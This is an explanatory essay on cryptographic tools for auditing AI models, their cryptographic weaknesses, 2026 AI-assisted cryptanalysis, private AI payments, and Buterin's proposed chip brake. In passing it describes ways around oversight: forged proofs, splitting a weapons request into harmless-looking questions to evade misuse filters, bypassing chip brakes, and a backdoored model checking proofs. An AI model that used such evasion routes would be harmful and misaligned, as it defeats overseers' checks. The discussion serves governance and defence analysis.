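Elliptic-curve proofs rely on the discrete logarithm problem. In a simple version, someone picks a secret exponent x and publishes the remainder of 2^x after division by 101. If x is 9, then 2^x is 512 and the remainder is 7. Anyone can find the 9 by trying exponents in turn, but on a 256-bit elliptic curve the best method known before 2026 takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 steps.

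A large quantum computer could quickly break elliptic-curve cryptography. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* cites an estimate that about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would be enough to break P-256, a widely used curve. Google had improved the quantum algorithm for such attacks but published only a zero-knowledge proof that the improved algorithm exists.

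Homomorphic encryption relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker has to find secret numbers from many equations, each off by a small random amount. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact. To save space, practical schemes make each new row of coefficients by shifting the previous one along. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice, and its regular pattern might help an attacker.

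Some multiparty protocols don't need a hard problem at all, because no computer can extract a secret from a single random share.

| Tool | What it assumes | Effect of a large quantum computer | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-based proofs, such as Sable | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and hashes behave like random numbers | No practical attack known | Developers can forge proofs |
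| Elliptic-curve proofs, such as zkLLM | Discrete logarithms are hard to find | Breaks them | Developers can forge proofs |
| Homomorphic encryption | Learning with errors is hard on structured lattices | No practical attack known | The developer can read the auditor's questions |
| The simplest multiparty protocols | Enough parties are honest | None | Colluding parties can read the others' inputs |
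| Enclaves | The hardware is sound, and nobody can forge the chip's signatures, which usually use elliptic curves | Breaks the signatures | Attackers can forge attestations and read secrets |

Faster multiparty protocols often add assumptions of their own. FuseFSS, for example, needs a generator whose output nobody can tell from random numbers.

### Forged proofs and exposed secrets

If someone breaks a proof system in 2030, developers will be able to forge proofs from then on. A proof from 2026 will still be good evidence if a reliable public record shows when it appeared. Without such a record, a developer could forge a proof in 2030 and backdate it.

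Breaking an encryption method also exposes data that was encrypted with it earlier. Anyone who recorded encrypted data in 2026 could read it if the method were broken by 2030, and upgrading the encryption in the meantime would not protect the recorded copies. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

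The harm depends on how long a secret stays valuable. A competitor may have little use for the weights of a four-year-old model, but questions about making a biological weapon could still be dangerous. In a homomorphic test, the developer receives the encrypted questions and can keep them indefinitely. Its weights never leave its machines, so the auditor bears most of this risk. In an enclave audit, both sides send their decryption keys over a network, and someone who recorded the traffic might eventually recover both sides' keys.

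Many zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem. In the game with the cups and the bucket, a faster computer wouldn't help Bob work out how many of the balls he counted came from the cup. Suppose Alice picks the bucket's number at random between 1 and a million, and a cup holds at most 9 balls. Bob can then learn something about the cup only if the total falls at the very bottom or top of the range, and the chance of that is nine in a million.

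In a proof with statistical zero knowledge, what the verifier sees is almost equally likely whatever the secret is, so even unlimited computing power would reveal almost nothing. If an assumption behind such a proof fails, developers can forge new proofs, but nobody can extract the weights from old ones. Proofs with only computational zero knowledge hide the secret only from people who can't solve some hard problem. A developer that wants to protect its weights for decades should check which kind it is using.

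A commitment can't both hide the weights and bind the developer to them against a computer with unlimited power. If only one set of weights fits the commitment, the computer could find it by trying every possibility. If several sets fit, it could find another one that opens the commitment. The usual elliptic-curve commitments are of the second type. Breaking them would not reveal the weights, but it would let a developer claim in 2030 that its 2026 commitment was to a different model.

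### What AI found in 2026

In July, AI contributed to an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme that none of the tools above depends on. In August, AI helped find flaws in eight published cryptographic constructions.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes a quantum algorithm for the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than earlier methods only for keys far larger than those in use. Similarly, a method that takes 1,000n² steps is faster than one that takes n³ only when n is above 1,000.

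At real key sizes, the new method is much slower than known attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a review group of 21 cryptographers calculated it would take at least 10³⁰¹ quantum operations. The group expects improvements but doesn't know whether they will ever make the attack practical. The proofs are solid. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that AI models checked 132 main theorems in Lean.

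This result matters more for homomorphic encryption than for the other tools above. CKKS, the scheme that most of the private tests used, relies on a close relative of the problem behind ML-KEM. The largest version of ML-KEM has a secret of 1,024 numbers, while CKKS with bootstrapping often uses 65,536. The reassuring estimate for ML-KEM therefore doesn't automatically apply to CKKS, which needs its own. Anthropic's other three papers increased confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. But switching CKKS to them would turn a row of 65,536 coefficients into a grid of 4.3 billion, further slowing homomorphic encryption, which is already very slow.

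On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move to the new standards immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected cryptography already in use, but it didn't identify the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The next day, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, separate from Anthropic's lattice work, but said there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

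Cryptographers tried to work out the rest from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) notes that the list covers common 256-bit curves and pairing-based cryptography but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. He concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA. Geller (2026) reported on 3 December in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

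Three days later the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, said today's computers could attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, which hides who sent cryptocurrency to whom. The foundation told Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers the blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

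Tornado Cash uses zkSNARKs on BN254, a pairing-friendly curve. Pairings let a verifier check the product of two hidden numbers, which allows very short proofs. The curve is probably the weak point because the NSA had just listed pairing-based cryptography, though Tornado Cash also depends on an unusual hash function. The advice to withdraw money suggests that the danger is forgery, since a forged proof could let a thief take other people's deposits.

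Ordinary Ethereum wallets use a different 256-bit curve, so if they are safe, the problem is probably narrower than Valsorda feared. The consequences for AI oversight depend on which reading is right:

- If BN254 is weak, developers could forge proofs made with ezkl, the software South and colleagues used to prove test scores.
- zkLLM uses another pairing-friendly curve, BLS12-381. Ethereum also relies on that curve, so the foundation's assurance about the blockchain is some evidence that zkLLM is safe.
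- If Valsorda is right about P-256, attackers could forge Intel's enclave attestations without touching the machine. AMD's use P-384.
- Sable and FlashProve rely on hashes, so a weakness in elliptic curves would not let anyone forge their proofs.

Sabin also mentions speculation that AI might settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equals NP and the solving method is fast in practice, every hard problem in the table would become easy to solve. Multiparty protocols whose security depends only on honest parties would remain secure, and the secrets behind old proofs with statistical zero knowledge would stay hidden.

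### Errors above the assumptions

A proof system can also fail even if the mathematical problems it relies on stay hard. The usual security argument for the Fiat–Shamir transform treats the hash function as a source of truly random numbers, but a hash function is a fixed program that a cheating prover can study. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this difference can let a prover cheat in a practical type of proof built on sum-check, whichever hash function the proof uses.

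Their false statements concern programs designed for the attack, so the result doesn't show that anyone can forge a proof about an ordinary language model. But it is a good reason for a regulator to approve the program a proof covers, instead of accepting whatever program the developer submits.

Designers have also used unproved conjectures to keep proofs short. In a hash-based proof, the prover encodes its data as a longer string and the verifier checks random positions in it. Suppose the string is four times as long as the data. Under an optimistic conjecture, a cheating prover passes each check with a probability of about 1/4, so 50 checks reduce its chance of success to about 2^−100. The proven bound is only about 1/2 per check, so the verifier needs 100 checks to reach the same level. In late 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved the strongest versions of the conjecture in *On Reed–Solomon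 Proximity Gaps Conjectures* and proposed weaker ones. A cautious designer can use the proven bound, which makes this part of the proof about twice as long.

A more mundane failure is a mistake in the circuit, the list of equations that a proof covers. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2, a circuit might contain the equation 17 = 5q + r. The circuit must also check that r is between 0 and 4. Without that check, q = 1 and r = 12 would satisfy the equation, and a developer could prove a wrong answer. The verifier would not notice, because those values satisfy every equation on the list.

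In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that missing checks have let attackers forge transactions in real systems. Developers have reason to remove checks, because each one slows proving and many are redundant, but removing them safely is difficult. For example, suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that both x and y are between 0 and 10. Removing either check is safe because the other check and the equation imply it, but removing both would let x = 25 and y = −15 pass.

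Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes a constraint from a circuit only if the remaining constraints still guarantee it. On circuits from ezkl and zkml, two common frameworks for AI models, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and cut proving time by a third. The tool ensures that the shorter circuit is no easier to cheat than the original, but it can't detect constraints that were missing from the original.

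### Preparing for a failure

Machine-checked verifiers such as FlashProve's protect against many of these errors, but not against a broken hash function, because the Lean proof has to assume that the hash function is secure. Larger parameters help against attacks that improve gradually. For example, moving from a 256-bit curve to a 384-bit one increases the number of steps in the best long-known attack from about 2^128 to 2^192, though neither curve would withstand a large quantum computer.

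Since nobody knows which assumption will fail next, designers also need to be able to replace one component without rebuilding the whole system. Cryptographers call this agility, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of moving to the new standards. Anthropic also recommends hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one. In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides derive their key from both methods, so an eavesdropper has to break both to read the messages.

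A regulator could also require two proofs of the same claim from proof systems that rely on different assumptions. As with an audit repeated on different enclaves, this would make forgery harder but leaks more likely, and the developer would have to pay for both proofs. Developers also need to renew old commitments while the old hash function is still secure, by committing to the same weights with a new one and proving that the two commitments match. After the old function fails, such a proof would no longer show which weights the developer had originally committed to.

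Hardware is the hardest part to replace. Sabin reports that the NSA has warned that some equipment keeps the same protections for its whole working life. A network tap installed under a treaty might have to hash traffic for many years, so its designers would want a way to update the hash function. But either side could use software updates to tamper with the tap, so both governments would have to approve every update.

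## How far does the cypherpunk idea carry over to AI safety?

The cypherpunks expected cryptography to favour the defender, and for private messages it mostly does. Only part of that advantage carries over to checking AI. Forging a proof about a model can be as infeasible as breaking a good cipher. But honest developers need a lot of computation to produce such proofs, outsiders can't produce them without the developer's help, and the secrets they protect often belong to companies.

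### Who pays?

Encrypting a message takes almost no computation, whereas proving an answer with FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing the answer. Enclaves add far less computation, but they don't protect against someone with physical access to the machine.

Timothy May expected faster computers to make cryptography fast enough for everyday use, and they did, because people's messages hardly got longer. Faster chips help less with proofs about AI. If chips double in speed and a developer responds with a model that needs twice the computation, the proof takes as long as before. Reducing the overhead of a proof requires better proof methods.

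A person who encrypts a letter benefits from doing so, but a developer that supplies proofs with its model's answers pays mostly to reassure other people, and a rival that skipped the proofs could charge less.

Checking fewer answers takes less work, but it gives a developer some chance of cheating undetected. Suppose a developer can save $10 million by breaking a rule, and spot checks have a 10% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Spot checks therefore rely on punishment to deter cheating, whereas a cipher protects its user even if nobody punishes the people who try to break it.

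### Who has to agree?

Anyone can encrypt a message without asking permission, which is why May thought governments could not stop encryption. But a proof about a secret model has to come from someone who knows the weights. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to check its model can decline to make the proof, without having to break any cryptography.

Someone has to be able to require AI companies to provide proofs. A hospital choosing between five similar models could require them in its contract, but a hospital that needed the one best model probably could not. Contracts also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A law could cover those, and a treaty could cover models in other countries. Contracts, laws and treaties all depend on courts, regulators or governments, which May hoped to make much less powerful.

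Outsiders can check some things without consent, such as whether a service's answers fit a model with public weights. But they can learn much less about a model whose developer keeps the weights secret and refuses to cooperate.

### Whose secrets?

The cypherpunks wanted to shield individuals from governments and large companies. A proof of training shields a company's weights and data from the public and regulators. That can be worthwhile, since stolen weights could be dangerous. But it may also add to a large company's power over its customers, which is the kind of imbalance the cypherpunks wanted secrecy to offset.

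When individuals use AI, their main secrets are their prompts, which can reveal illnesses, debts or political opinions. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin propose a way to pay for an AI service without letting the provider link requests to a person or to one another. The user deposits money under a commitment to a secret number. Each request uses a numbered ticket and comes with a zero-knowledge proof that its sender is one of the depositors and has enough credit left.

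The proof has to show that (i + 1) × C ≤ D + R, where i is the ticket number, starting from 0, C is the most a request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total refunded so far. If C is $0.50, the deposit alone covers 200 requests. If each request actually costs $0.20 and the provider refunds the other $0.30, the deposit and refunds together cover 498.

To stop people from using a ticket twice, the scheme uses the school algebra that can split a key among several parties. Each ticket has its own line, which crosses the vertical axis at k, and each request reveals one point on the line. Suppose k is 20 and the line is y = 20 + 3x. One request reveals (5, 35), which is not enough to find k. A different request with the same ticket reveals another point, such as (9, 47). The provider can then calculate that the slope is 3 and k is 20, and claim the deposit.

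A second deposit is meant to deter misuse. If a prompt breaks the provider's rules, such as by asking how to build a weapon, the provider can have this deposit destroyed but can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations. A public record shows how often the provider has deposits destroyed. Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the payment system would find the offender's deposit, since the number attached to the request is designed not to identify anyone.

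The provider still reads every prompt, so it can catch one that is openly dangerous, but it can't tell which prompts came from the same customer. If someone split a weapons project into 40 questions that each looked harmless, a provider with ordinary accounts might notice that one customer had asked them all. Under this scheme, the questions would seem to come from 40 different customers. Keeping prompts unlinked also protects dissidents. One commenter on the proposal gives the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant and later about overthrowing the Iranian government. If the provider could link the two questions, it would have a clue to where the dissident eats.

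Losing a $500 second deposit might deter a teenager, but a foreign intelligence service could pay again and continue the abuse. Mistakes would hurt honest users. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million harmless requests a day, 1,000 deposits a day would be at risk. A user who wanted to appeal might have to reveal the prompt, which the scheme was supposed to keep private.

Other readers doubted that the scheme would provide much privacy. One argued that a long-term user's prompts would eventually reveal the user's identity. A former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that the length and timing of answers could link requests even if the payments didn't. He suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which he estimated would raise costs by 20% to 40%.

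He also suggested hiding the prompts inside an enclave. But then the provider couldn't spot the weapons question either, unless its misuse filter ran inside the enclave too. Such a filter could track each user's earlier questions and release only a warning. This would be structured transparency applied to customers instead of developers. Somebody would still have to decide what the filter should flag, and with no staff reading prompts, a new kind of misuse could go unnoticed for a long time.

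### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, has tried to build a broader approach to AI on values close to the cypherpunks'. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as long as these don't rely on a powerful central authority. His model is Switzerland, which had little central government but survived among stronger neighbours partly because of its mountains.

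Buterin distrusts central authority partly because AI could free rulers from depending on other people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population and fight their wars, and those people could be inattentive or refuse orders. With AI surveillance and robot armies, a very small group could control a country, perhaps permanently. He therefore objected to plans for safe AI that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". In all nine small polls he ran online, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it, though people who answer Buterin's polls may be unusually wary of monopolies.

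Vitalik Buterin counts zero-knowledge proofs and blockchains as defensive technologies because they let people establish trust without a central gatekeeper. In *d/acc* (2025), he imagined thousands of air sensors detecting a new virus, with zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy protecting the people who share the data.

In February 2026 Buterin applied the idea to AI services. ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) lists the tools he wanted: models that run on people's own machines, anonymous payments, better cryptography for private use of AI, and software that lets users check a server's proofs and enclave attestations. These tools fit the cypherpunks' aims because they protect the people who use AI, but they wouldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model.

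Buterin also thinks AI can remove an obstacle that held the cypherpunks back. According to Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, he argued that verifying everything was never practical because people wouldn't check all the code themselves, and that language models can now check it for them. This could make proofs much more useful to ordinary people, who can't tell whether a proof covers what a company says it covers. But they would have to trust the model that does the checking, which could contain a backdoor.

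### A brake on AI chips

The objection to d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there isn't time to build enough defences, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous work. His own examples give this some support, because people repaired the ozone layer and cleaned up city air after the damage had begun, and a hostile superintelligence might not leave time for that.

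His first answer was legal liability for harm caused by AI, placed on users and on the companies that build or offer the models. He also suggested holding owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment, which would give them a reason to secure it.

If liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Every new industrial AI chip would include a small security chip that let it run only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Any of the three could stop the chips by refusing to sign.

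The signatures would be the same for every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. Buterin suggests the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. This would make it harder for the three bodies to sign secretly for a favoured army during a halt.

A 90% cut would stretch a three-month training run to two and a half years, and a 99% cut would stretch it to 25 years, if the run kept the same share of the remaining computing power. But the brake would have to be built into chips long before an emergency, because it wouldn't affect older chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and no old chips wore out, chips with the brake would provide 90% of it after about 3.3 years and 99% after about 6.6.

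Unlike a proof of training, the brake would add almost nothing to a developer's costs until somebody used it. Governments and chipmakers would have to agree to install it, but after that it would work without any developer's cooperation. Its users would, however, have to rely on the hardware to resist tampering. Buterin calls liability and the brake "temporary stopgaps", because he expects whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

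### Could it restrain anyone?

One critic called the proposed halt naive without military enforcement and was sure such enforcement would not happen. Coinlive reports that Buterin agreed the task was daunting but said the same of almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI.

A determined state could try to remove or bypass the security chips. If this took an hour per chip, 50 people would need about a year to alter 100,000 chips, and any of them might reveal the plan. But the state could start before a halt, and it could work much faster if it found a flaw that let it switch off the brake through software. It could also make chips without the brake in its own factories. Buterin wants random inspections, but inspectors would still have to find hidden chips. The brake would probably work best on companies that rent computing power openly, although he thinks armed forces are the most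 likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

The opposite worry is that such hardware would work too well and give its controllers dangerous power. If three bodies must all sign to keep the chips running, any one of them could shut down the world's AI industry, or threaten to. A body could also cause a shutdown by accident. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of an unintended worldwide halt would be about 14% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make this very unlikely, but two bodies could then keep the chips running against the third's wishes.

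Buterin replies that the brake would apply only to industrial chips, and that having to go online every week would be annoying enough to stop governments from extending it to personal computers. A government that wanted to control its citizens' computers might accept the annoyance. The better protection in his design is that the brake stops chips regardless of what they are used for. This makes it hard to use for censorship, but pulling it to stop a weapons programme would also stop a hospital's AI. By contrast, hardware that can prove what a model trained on could enforce a ban on weapons research, but a censor could use it equally well to enforce a ban on political books.

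Some people object to slowing AI at all. In April 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic. Verdon promotes effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the name Beff Jezos. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises that view as "go faster, progress is the only path forward".

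Buterin accepts much of the case for developing technology quickly. In his 2023 essay, he says that delaying technology even by a decade does enormous harm, and he criticises regulators for approving vaccines too slowly. Suppose a two-year halt delayed medicines that would have saved a million lives a year, so two million people died. With eight billion people alive, the halt would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. An accelerationist could reply that the risk was never that large, or that a halt would increase the risk by giving the lead to whoever evaded it.

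Anonymous payments and models that run on personal computers protect their users whether AI development speeds up or slows down, and people can adopt many of these tools without waiting for governments to agree.
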